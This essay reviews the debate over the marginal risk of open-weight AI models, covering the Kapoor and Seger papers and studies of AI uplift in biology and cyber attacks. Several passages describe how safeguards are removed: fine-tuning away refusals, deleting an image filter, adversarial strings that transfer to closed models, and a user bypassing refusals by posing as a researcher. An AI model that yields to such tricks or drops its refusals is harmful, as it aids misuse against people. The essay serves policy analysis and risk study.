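# The marginal-risk debate over "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models"

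## What is marginal risk, and how does the paper assess it?

The marginal-risk debate is a dispute in AI policy about models that anyone can download. Some researchers and officials want developers to hold back the most capable ones, because nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Others reply that the evidence for these fears is thin. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed addressing the dispute by asking how much danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with web search, older software and models that stay under their developers' control.

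The paper is about foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that are widely available for download (the paper's own term is "open foundation model"). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service such as ChatGPT. Much of the argument depends on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, but it can also remove safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to stop misuse.

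### Where the paper came from

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text descriptions, in August 2022. Users soon bypassed its filters, and pornography made with models derived from it spread online, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Someone leaked them within days, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain about the release strategy. Meta later made the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, widely available.

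President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. That December, several of the paper's eventual authors published a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), in which they called marginal risk the critical question and said the evidence for it was quite limited. The full paper followed on 27 February 2024, a week after the NTIA asked the public for comment on more than 50 questions. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted it that summer as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new experiments.

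"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" has 25 authors from 16 organisations. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and about half of the authors worked at universities. Others came from civil society or from firms with a stake in open models: Meta, which publishes the Llama family; Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download; and GitHub. All of them wrote on their own behalf, not their employers'. Their affiliations are relevant but not decisive, because the paper gives reasons for each judgement that readers can check.

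### What sets open weights apart

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are accessible, even if the developer withholds the training data and code, sets an age limit or forbids certain uses in the licence. They admit that dividing models into open and closed simplifies a range of release practices, but they keep the division because many of the feared harms begin when the developer gives up exclusive control.

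They trace both the benefits and the risks to five properties of open-weight models.

- **Broader access.** Restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce, as the LLaMA leak had shown. Lack of expertise or computing power still keeps some people out.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts away. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, though on their own terms, and researchers have removed safeguards that way as well.
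- **Local use.** A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone.
- **No way to rescind access.** The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies stay where they are and users can pass them on.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer does not see what people ask of the model. A partial exception is a company that hosts models for others, since it knows which ones its customers run and could cooperate with the developer.

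"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" predicts several benefits from open weights. They should spread the power to decide what a model may do, help innovation, science and transparency, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. The paper qualifies nearly all of these claims. Developers of open models rarely see the user feedback that helps closed models improve. Some kinds of research, such as tracing where a bias came from, require training data as well as weights. Competition may grow among companies that build on models, but hardly among those that sell chips and computing power. The paper also acknowledges that the size of the economic benefit is largely undocumented.

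### Marginal risk as a difference

Marginal risk, in the paper's sense, is the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or from technology that existed before. One can write it as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline*

Kapoor and colleagues describe the idea in words, and the formula is only shorthand for it. In an invented example, fraudsters steal $100 million a year by email, and would steal $103 million once a new model is out and email providers have adjusted their filters. The absolute risk is $103 million and the marginal risk is $3 million. "Marginal" here means additional, not small. If fraudsters had stolen only $5 million with the old tools, the same total would mean a marginal risk of $98 million.

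Marginal risk can also be negative, when a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, allows for this by defining marginal risk as an increase or a decrease in risk. It also reports a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

An open model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. A new image model may add a lot of risk compared with Photoshop, but less compared with a closed image model whose filters miss some harmful requests. Kapoor and colleagues accept either baseline, as well as hypothetical ones. They insist that anyone comparing an open release with a closed one check how well the closed model's safeguards work, because users can often get around a model's refusals. Researchers later divided over which baseline should count.

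### The six steps

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" takes its procedure from threat modelling, a method used in computer security to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the procedure to one misuse vector, or specific way of doing harm, at a time. One example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to their victims.

The first step is **threat identification**. The analyst specifies the misuse, who would carry it out, and how, since a lone fraudster and a state agency have different methods and resources. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware are separate threats that need separate analyses.

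The analyst then establishes the **existing risk**, which is the harm the threat does in a world without open-weight models. For phishing, this is the damage that scams already cause. The third step is to identify **existing defences**. The paper includes both technical defences, such as spam filters and operating systems that warn about dangerous downloads, and legal ones, such as laws with penalties.

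One can look for **evidence of marginal risk** only once those are known. A model may add little risk for two reasons. It may duplicate something people already have, as when a language model repeats biological facts from Wikipedia. Or it may add to the attack in a way that existing defences can handle. For example, a filter that checks the sender and the link can stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. The marginal risk is larger where the model enables something that was not possible before, or produces so much harmful material that the defences fail.

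**Ease of defence** covers how email providers, police and legislators will respond after a model's release, sometimes using the same models. An assessment made on release day can therefore overstate or understate the risk. Finally, the analyst states the **uncertainties and assumptions**, such as how fast models will improve, how far the cost of running them will fall and how quickly attackers will adapt.

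"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates marginal risk with words such as "low" and "considerable" rather than numbers, and it sets no threshold at which a marginal risk becomes unacceptable. Analysts who follow its procedure have to show how they reached their conclusions, so two people who disagree about phishing can find out whether they disagree about the model or about the spam filters.

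### A case where the risk is considerable

Kapoor and colleagues work through two cases themselves. They find that the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws was low with the models of early 2024. They find considerable marginal risk from digitally altered intimate images made without the consent of the person shown.

The threat comes from individuals, and from groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures. Much of this happened before open-weight image models existed. People used Photoshop and later simple face-swapping programs, and users of one Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Perpetrators have used such pictures for extortion. The defences were already weak. The software runs on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so protection depended mostly on the platforms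 where people share the images, helped by Stop NCII, a non-profit that coordinates takedowns.

The paper then assesses what open-weight models added, comparing them with both earlier tools and closed models. Earlier tools required some skill, but once someone shares an image model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of a particular person, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed models can enforce rules against such images, whereas users of open-weight models can easily get around them. The paper also cites documented victims, including teenage girls in a Spanish town.

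In assessing ease of defence, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that preventing the spread of image models is generally not feasible, because many run on a phone or a laptop. It considers a crackdown on variants built for this purpose, and on distribution of the images, both feasible and warranted. It leaves open whether new laws will work, given that people can share images anonymously or through encrypted channels. It assumes that models already released will continue to be misused whatever safeguards later ones have.

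Later evidence mostly supports them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a high-end consumer graphics card. These figures describe supply, however. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and ran no comparison with closed models, so the study is better evidence of the size of the problem than of the difference that openness makes.

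A test from the summer of 2026 comes closer to that comparison. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, prompted popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the top nine complied and that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Other closed services have done worse, and the closed baseline certainly includes some harm. Many of the paper's authors acknowledged notable cases tied to closed models in a response to the NTIA's questions published by Stanford HAI (2024).

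The tools in the 2026 test ran on Hugging Face's own cloud, where the company can check what they produce, but AI Forensics saw signs of such checks in just 3% of the tools it audited. Some of the harm therefore comes from lax hosting, which a company can fix without anyone withholding weights. This fits the paper's advice to look for remedies downstream of the model. European law has taken a similar approach. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It is too early to know how well the ban works. The Commission's first inquiries went to app stores, Google Search and Meta, although the AI Forensics researchers had argued that the tools sit further upstream.

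So the test does not always favour release. But a finding of considerable risk doesn't automatically support the restrictions then under discussion in Washington. The Stanford HAI brief pointed out that a licensing scheme for models that take enormous computing power to train would miss the image models behind this abuse, which take far less.

### The survey of seven studies

The best-known result of "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" is a survey of seven earlier studies, one for each of seven misuse vectors. The survey rates whether each study covered each of the six steps fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies were incomplete.

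The most important step is giving evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found no such evidence in four of the seven studies and partial evidence in two. Hazell (2023) showed that language models can write personalised phishing emails cheaply, but not that the emails get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. Musser (2023) calculated how much propagandists could save on writing, but left out the cost of distribution, such as running fake accounts that escape moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think this cost probably outweighs the saving. They also found no evidence of marginal risk in the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), or in the study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues.

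The two partial scores went to Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on voice-cloning scams and Lakatos's 2023 report on "undressing" services. Lakatos linked the growth of these services to open-weight models but did not compare those models with closed models or with Photoshop.

The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. They started from the finding that less than 1% of such material on forums where offenders share it was photorealistic and computer-generated. They described the existing defences, including the databases of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. Then they set out what would change. Offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused and could pass off real material as synthetic, while moderators and police would have to sift through far more material to find real victims.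 They found that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion and related models, and that users had switched off its watermarking. They also discussed possible countermeasures and the weaknesses of each. The study shows that a complete analysis was possible in 2023 for a harm that had already begun.

Kapoor and colleagues say that a study with an incomplete score isn't necessarily flawed, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open-weight models increase the risk to society. This is fair to the earlier researchers, most of whom were asking a different question. Hazell, for example, wanted to know whether a model could write the emails. To be selected, a study only had to analyse the misuse vector and discuss openness. It didn't have to compare models with other technology, so it is not surprising that the selected studies did badly on comparison.

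The survey also has only one study per vector, and the paper describes no systematic search that led to these seven. The authors scored the studies themselves and report no check by outside scorers. The survey leaves out two studies of biological risk, from RAND and OpenAI, that did compare language models with internet access, though a footnote mentions them. For intimate images, the chosen study was incomplete, yet the paper concludes from a wider set of sources that the marginal risk was considerable. An empty cell therefore describes one publication and reveals little about the danger or the rest of the literature. The abstract's broader claim, that current research is insufficient to characterise marginal risk, may well have been right in early 2024, but seven hand-picked studies can only illustrate it. In the survey's favour, the paper justifies every score and cites the relevant pages,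 so anyone who thinks it overlooked a better study can name it.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against concluding that a risk doesn't exist because nobody has shown it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they wrote that minimal marginal risk today doesn't rule out risks that arise when the underlying assumptions change. Their advice to government was firmer. In the Stanford HAI submission, the signatories held that, except for child abuse material and intimate images, substantive requirements for developers should wait for substantial empirical evidence. That is a view about who bears the burden of proof, which the survey can't settle. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe more than a delayed release could accept every score and still put the burden on the developer.

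The gap in the evidence has not closed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on technical safeguards, still counts the added risk of open-weight over closed models among its uncertainties, with a reference to Kapoor and colleagues. And according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models.

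### What the test leaves out

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" states that its six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. They include no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, and they do not account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

The procedure also covers only threats that someone has already thought of, because it begins by naming a misuse vector. This limit matters more for a new, more capable model than for one whose uses people have explored for years. Open weights make the problem worse because the developer cannot withdraw the model if an unforeseen danger emerges.

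"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also leaves the problem of coordination unsolved. To reduce intimate-image abuse, the developers of image models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as Civitai, which offered most of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. An analyst can identify who ought to cooperate but cannot make them do so.

The last exclusion concerns the worry among some researchers that advanced AI systems could escape human control, and that open-weight models might contribute to this. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues call such takeover scenarios speculative and do not consider them. The paper therefore does not address the concern of readers whose main reason to restrict open weights is loss of control. Its definition covers intentional misuse by people, so it also leaves out accidents.

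## Why did the GovAI authors want limits on releasing highly capable models?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that open release had mostly done good so far, but that some models expected soon could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. GovAI, a British research organisation, published the paper that September, five months before Kapoor and colleagues proposed their test, so it is not a reply to them. Elizabeth Seger's 21 co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Two of them, Julian Hazell and Aviv Ovadya, also wrote studies that Kapoor's group later scored.

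### The models they had in mind

The GovAI authors defined a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoided the common term "frontier model" because a model can still be dangerous after newer ones overtake it. They were mainly worried about extreme harms, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. To indicate the scale, they cited tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their main examples were help with biological or chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

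The GovAI authors call it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. They did not claim that any existing model was already too risky, and in a footnote they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Assuming something for safety's sake is different from predicting it, but the paper moves between the two, and readers can easily confuse them.

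Their most direct evidence was a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the closed model Claude. After tests by biosecurity experts, the company reported that a model without safeguards could speed up an attempt to misuse biology, compared with internet access alone. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become real within two to three years. Anthropic did compare the risk with a baseline, but it competes with open models.

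### Why a release is hard to correct

Both papers accept that a developer cannot recall published weights. Seger and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from this because they also expected the usual safeguards to fail. A user could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning could restore abilities that the developer had trained away, although adding new ones took suitable data, computing power and skill.

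Researchers had also used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This complicates any comparison with a closed baseline. If an open release makes closed models easier to misuse, some of the harm done with closed models results from that release.

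They also didn't expect cost to keep attackers out for long. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but no more than about 6 cents to run for a 750-word prompt. An attacker might need only a few answers if one revealed a critical flaw in the software behind a power grid.

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. Users of ordinary software have a reason to update because a patch protects them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, still starts from the premises that release is irreversible and that safeguards can be removed.

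### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Open-source programmers have long argued that publishing code makes it safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. Seger and colleagues examined this argument using five factors from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). That paper provides a framework for judging whether a publication will be more useful to those who want to misuse a technology or to those who want to prevent misuse.

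**Counterfactual possession** is the chance that attackers or defenders would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers can often find software flaws themselves, so publishing one may tell them little. **Absorption and application capacity** is how well each side can understand and use what it reads. **Resources for solution finding** are the extra people who will work on a defence once they know about the problem. The last two factors are the **availability of effective solutions** and the **cost of propagating them**. A software patch is usually easy to write and fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing software flaws therefore often helps defenders more than attackers.

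Seger's group expected the answers to be worse for highly capable AI models. Publishing the weights greatly increases attackers' knowledge of a model's weaknesses and their ability to exploit them. Fixes are slow and expensive to develop and seldom complete, partly because researchers have a poor understanding of how the models work inside. Addressing some kinds of misuse requires changes in society as well as in the model. Fixes also don't reach every copy. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, the group called its conclusion tentative, and it expected the balance to vary with the model, its use and the components released.

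The GovAI authors concede elsewhere in the paper that people who build on open-source software fail to install patches more often than not, which weakens the contrast with software.

The comparison also leaves unclear what needs defending. If someone publishes a flaw in a web server, attackers will target the web server and defenders will repair it. An AI model is usually the attacker's tool, and the target is something else, such as a hospital's network. Repairing the model does not protect the hospital, because the attacker keeps the old copy. But the hospital's software supplier may be able to use the same model to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. For cyberattacks, then, defenders may regain some of the advantages they have with software. They gain much less against a new pathogen, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a patch. The GovAI authors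 considered using AI for defence, but they thought the methods too undeveloped to rely on.

Asking about counterfactual possession, or whether an attacker could have got the same knowledge anyway, is already asking about marginal risk, or what the publication adds. Kapoor and colleagues cite Shevlane and Dafoe too. The GovAI authors also borrowed Anthropic's description of the models that concerned them most, which includes models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline without language models. They had the concept of marginal risk in 2023, but they did not estimate how much a model would add for any kind of attack.

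### Substitutes for open release

The case for withholding weights also depends on what people would lose. Seger and colleagues considered three benefits of open release: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. They thought other arrangements could provide much of each. With structured access, outside researchers could test and even fine-tune a model through an interface that the developer monitors. In a staged release, the developer offers increasingly powerful versions through this kind of interface and watches how people use them. Having to add many safeguards between stages is a warning against publishing the weights, because users who have the weights could remove those safeguards.

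They acknowledged that restricting access has drawbacks. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, needs nearly full access. Developers might favour friendly researchers and could steer research through the permissions they grant, so the paper suggests that an independent body allocate access. Another proposal was to let vetted groups download the weights, but LLaMA had already leaked after Meta shared it in a similar way.

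They also doubted that open weights would spread power as widely as supporters hoped. Open release lets more people build things with AI but does little to give the public a say in how companies develop it. The original developer can also use outsiders' improvements in its own products. The GovAI authors looked to citizens' assemblies and regulation by democratic governments to give the public more say.

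The GovAI authors therefore recommend that developers assess a model before publishing it, including what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and consider less risky ways of sharing it. They want standards bodies and open-source communities to work out which components are safe to release. Where the stakes are high enough, they think governments should enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines. They also warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

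### How the paper scored

Kapoor and colleagues used their six steps to score only the paper's treatment of cybersecurity. The paper's main passage on cyberattacks is a single paragraph in a list of possible misuses.

| Step | What they found |
|---|---|
| Threat identification | The main threat is the creation of malware, in very broad terms, with no clear attackers named |
| Existing risk | Nothing on how common malware attacks are, what damage they do or which kinds are in scope |
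| Existing defences | Some examples, such as bug bounties, but no close look at how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No evidence that open-weight models had contributed to attacks, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Ease of defence | A brief discussion of bug bounties, but no estimate of how far defences would reduce the added risk, and nothing on using language models for cyberdefence |
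| Uncertainties and assumptions | An admission that the offence-defence balance is tentative, but no analysis of it for cybersecurity or of attackers' resources |

Most of this is accurate, but it gives bug bounties too much credit. The GovAI authors discuss bounties as rewards for finding faults in AI models, which allow outside scrutiny without publishing the weights. These bounties do not protect computers from malware.

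The finding on closed models is a little harsh. The GovAI paper does argue that open release is riskier than structured access, because users can remove safeguards and fine-tune without oversight. But it argues this about models in general and gives no evidence about malware, so it was reasonable to ask how much help attackers could already get by tricking or fine-tuning closed models.

The paper's central claim is that a developer should not publish a model's weights if the model's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither a low score nor a lack of evidence about malware in 2023 refutes that claim, but the lack of evidence does weaken the case for thinking that the risks would soon outweigh the benefits.

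### Who has to prove what?

The deeper disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to wait for evidence of a significant marginal risk before considering further measures. The GovAI authors want developers to investigate the risks before releasing a model and to be willing to withhold it.

Kapoor's group is right that a plausible story about misuse is not enough to justify limiting a release. Nobody can test a general-purpose model in every possible use, so requiring proof of safety would stop every release, including those that help hospitals and researchers. The GovAI authors are also right that evidence of real attacks with an open model can arrive only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

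In an invented example, publishing a model now would bring $5 billion more in benefits than structured access but carry a 0.5% chance of enabling a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, which leaves an expected gain of $2.5 billion. If the developer can instead wait a year, losing $1 billion in benefits, and learn from tests whether the model is dangerous, the expected gain rises to almost $4 billion, because the developer will publish only if the model is safe.

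That result is easy to reverse, since publishing immediately is better if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2%. It is also better if the tests reveal nothing, because the delay then costs money without improving the decision. The argument for caution is therefore strongest when a delay is short and informative, but the 0.5% figure still needs justification.

Analysts can enter forecasts into the six steps as assumptions, and Kapoor's group even accepts speculative threat models if researchers can argue that the results would generalise. But the procedure has no rule for weighing a forecast against missing evidence, so an analyst who records the 0.5% as an assumption may still not know whether to release the model.

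Tests before release can narrow this gap. A developer can remove an unreleased model's safeguards, give the model to one group of people but not another, and compare how well the two groups do. This yields evidence of marginal risk while the developer can still withhold the weights. Such tests would satisfy many of the recommendations in both papers, but few developers of open models do enough testing of any kind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all the evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none.

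### Where the camps converged

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gathered experts with widely varied views in Bellagio, Italy. They included Seger, two of Kapoor's co-authors (Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron), and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face. That July the 18 participants published a joint statement, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* by Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024). They spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the statement is not a reply to the scoring.

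Each camp could recognise its own position in the statement. The signatories agreed that a small subset of models, particularly some future ones, could justify "precautionary friction", meaning staged release or structured access before any fully open release. They also agreed that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed, though they called this judgement tentative.

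Bateman and colleagues left the burden of proof unsettled. In their view, how much risk and uncertainty a decision-maker should accept is a value judgement. They also report disagreement about whether better tests would help. Some hope tests will show when a model is nearing a danger zone. Others expect endless dispute about where that zone lies, which would force decision-makers to rely on simpler rules. One such rule is the precautionary principle, the idea that one should act against a possible great harm before science has fully established the cause. Bateman and colleagues also warn that people with an interest in delay could exploit demands for more evidence, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases. Calls for precaution could be exploited too, since developers of closed models stand to gain from limits on open ones.

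By 2026 members of the two groups were working together. Seger and Bommasani co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with Henderson, two more of Kapoor's co-authors and others. Seger has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. In 2023 she and her co-authors had been warier of that argument. Her remark is compatible with their warning about extreme risks, because as models become more capable, releasing one can do more harm, but keeping it private also gives a company more power.

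## Do open-weight models add to the risk of biological and cyber attacks?

AI models can give would-be attackers some help with biological and cyber attacks, but there is much less evidence that publishing a model's weights increases the danger. Most experiments with people have compared AI only with the internet. Such an experiment may show that people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine, without showing whether they would do better with an open-weight model than with a closed one whose safeguards they can get around. Even if open release adds risk, one more release may add little once similar models are available.

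### A hackathon with an altered Llama 2

For biology, the survey by Kapoor and colleagues scored *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), a study built around a hackathon at MIT. The 17 participants, who ranged from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how a terrorist might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

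Each participant put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. Meta's version nearly always refused, but outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the other to stop refusing, so it nearly always tried to help. Nobody collected all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one participant came very close. The altered model also made up facts and references, which wasted participants' time.

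No group in the study did the exercise with the internet alone, so it cannot show how much more progress participants made with the model than they would have made with a search engine. Kapoor's group gave the study full marks for identifying the threat, partial marks for existing defences and no marks for the other four steps. They found that it did not describe how a lone attacker would proceed without AI or give evidence about the misuse of closed models. They also noted that it left out controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA.

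Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the point about the internet. They claimed that the model made complex material quicker to understand and helped people judge which ideas were feasible, not that it supplied information people could not get elsewhere. These benefits are why people use chatbots for things they could look up. The claim is plausible, but measuring whether the model made the work quicker or easier would have required a comparison group.

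The hackathon did use Meta's version of the model as another kind of baseline. The researchers told participants to make their bad intentions obvious so that this version would behave like a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker might gain from open weights if closed models refused reliably, but not that they did. One participant got past the refusals of Meta's version by posing as a vaccine researcher. In *Public Weights?* (2023), a colleague of some of the researchers, writing as jefftk, liked much about the paper but thought it was unclear which claim it was making.

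### The controlled studies of early 2024

Two other studies did include people who had only internet access. Kapoor's group cited both as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack.

The first study came from RAND, an American research organisation. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale.

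The teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and the others 3.52. The 0.22-point difference was well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. But with so few teams, the reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so a real improvement of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

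One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The result therefore applies to models with at least some working safeguards, and provides little evidence about an equally capable model with its safeguards removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Outside specialists marked their answers to five research tasks without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects.

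The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. This may be why they gained more than the students, or they may have known better what to ask. The study's design makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for open weights.

OpenAI read its result as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts a little. RAND was less careful, announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). With only twelve teams, its study could not establish that. Kapoor's group could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a significant effect, but the two studies are weak evidence that there was none. Both are also out of date, since they tested models from 2023.

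### Better answers, but not much more success in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 used much stronger models, and at first sight their results conflict.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on written and computer-based problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models to their full ability.

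The study had weaknesses. Only ten people took the written tests, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it, and another 47 did the programming tasks. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it agrees with earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting problems in their own specialities.

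Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They gave safety training but no scientific instruction.

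Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

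The two studies are consistent if knowing what to do is only part of the work. The models gave the laboratory participants useful instructions for routine procedures, but often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for harder ones. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The trial gives some support to the suggestion Kapoor's group made in 2024 that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack.

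This support is limited, however. Both studies tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice. They also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued from examples that models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) cites this as a case where tests can reveal a risk but can't rule one out.

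The two trials mainly used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so they measured what AI adds beyond the internet, not what open weights add beyond closed models. But two details are indirectly relevant to open weights. Hong's group gave participants models without the usual safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and this made the models closer to open-weight ones of the same ability. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The easier it is to get such information from closed models, the less an equally capable open-weight model adds to the risk.

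### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tests.

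This is much better than testing only the version the developer plans to publish. A released model that refuses dangerous questions may score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, but that score no longer applies once someone removes the refusals.

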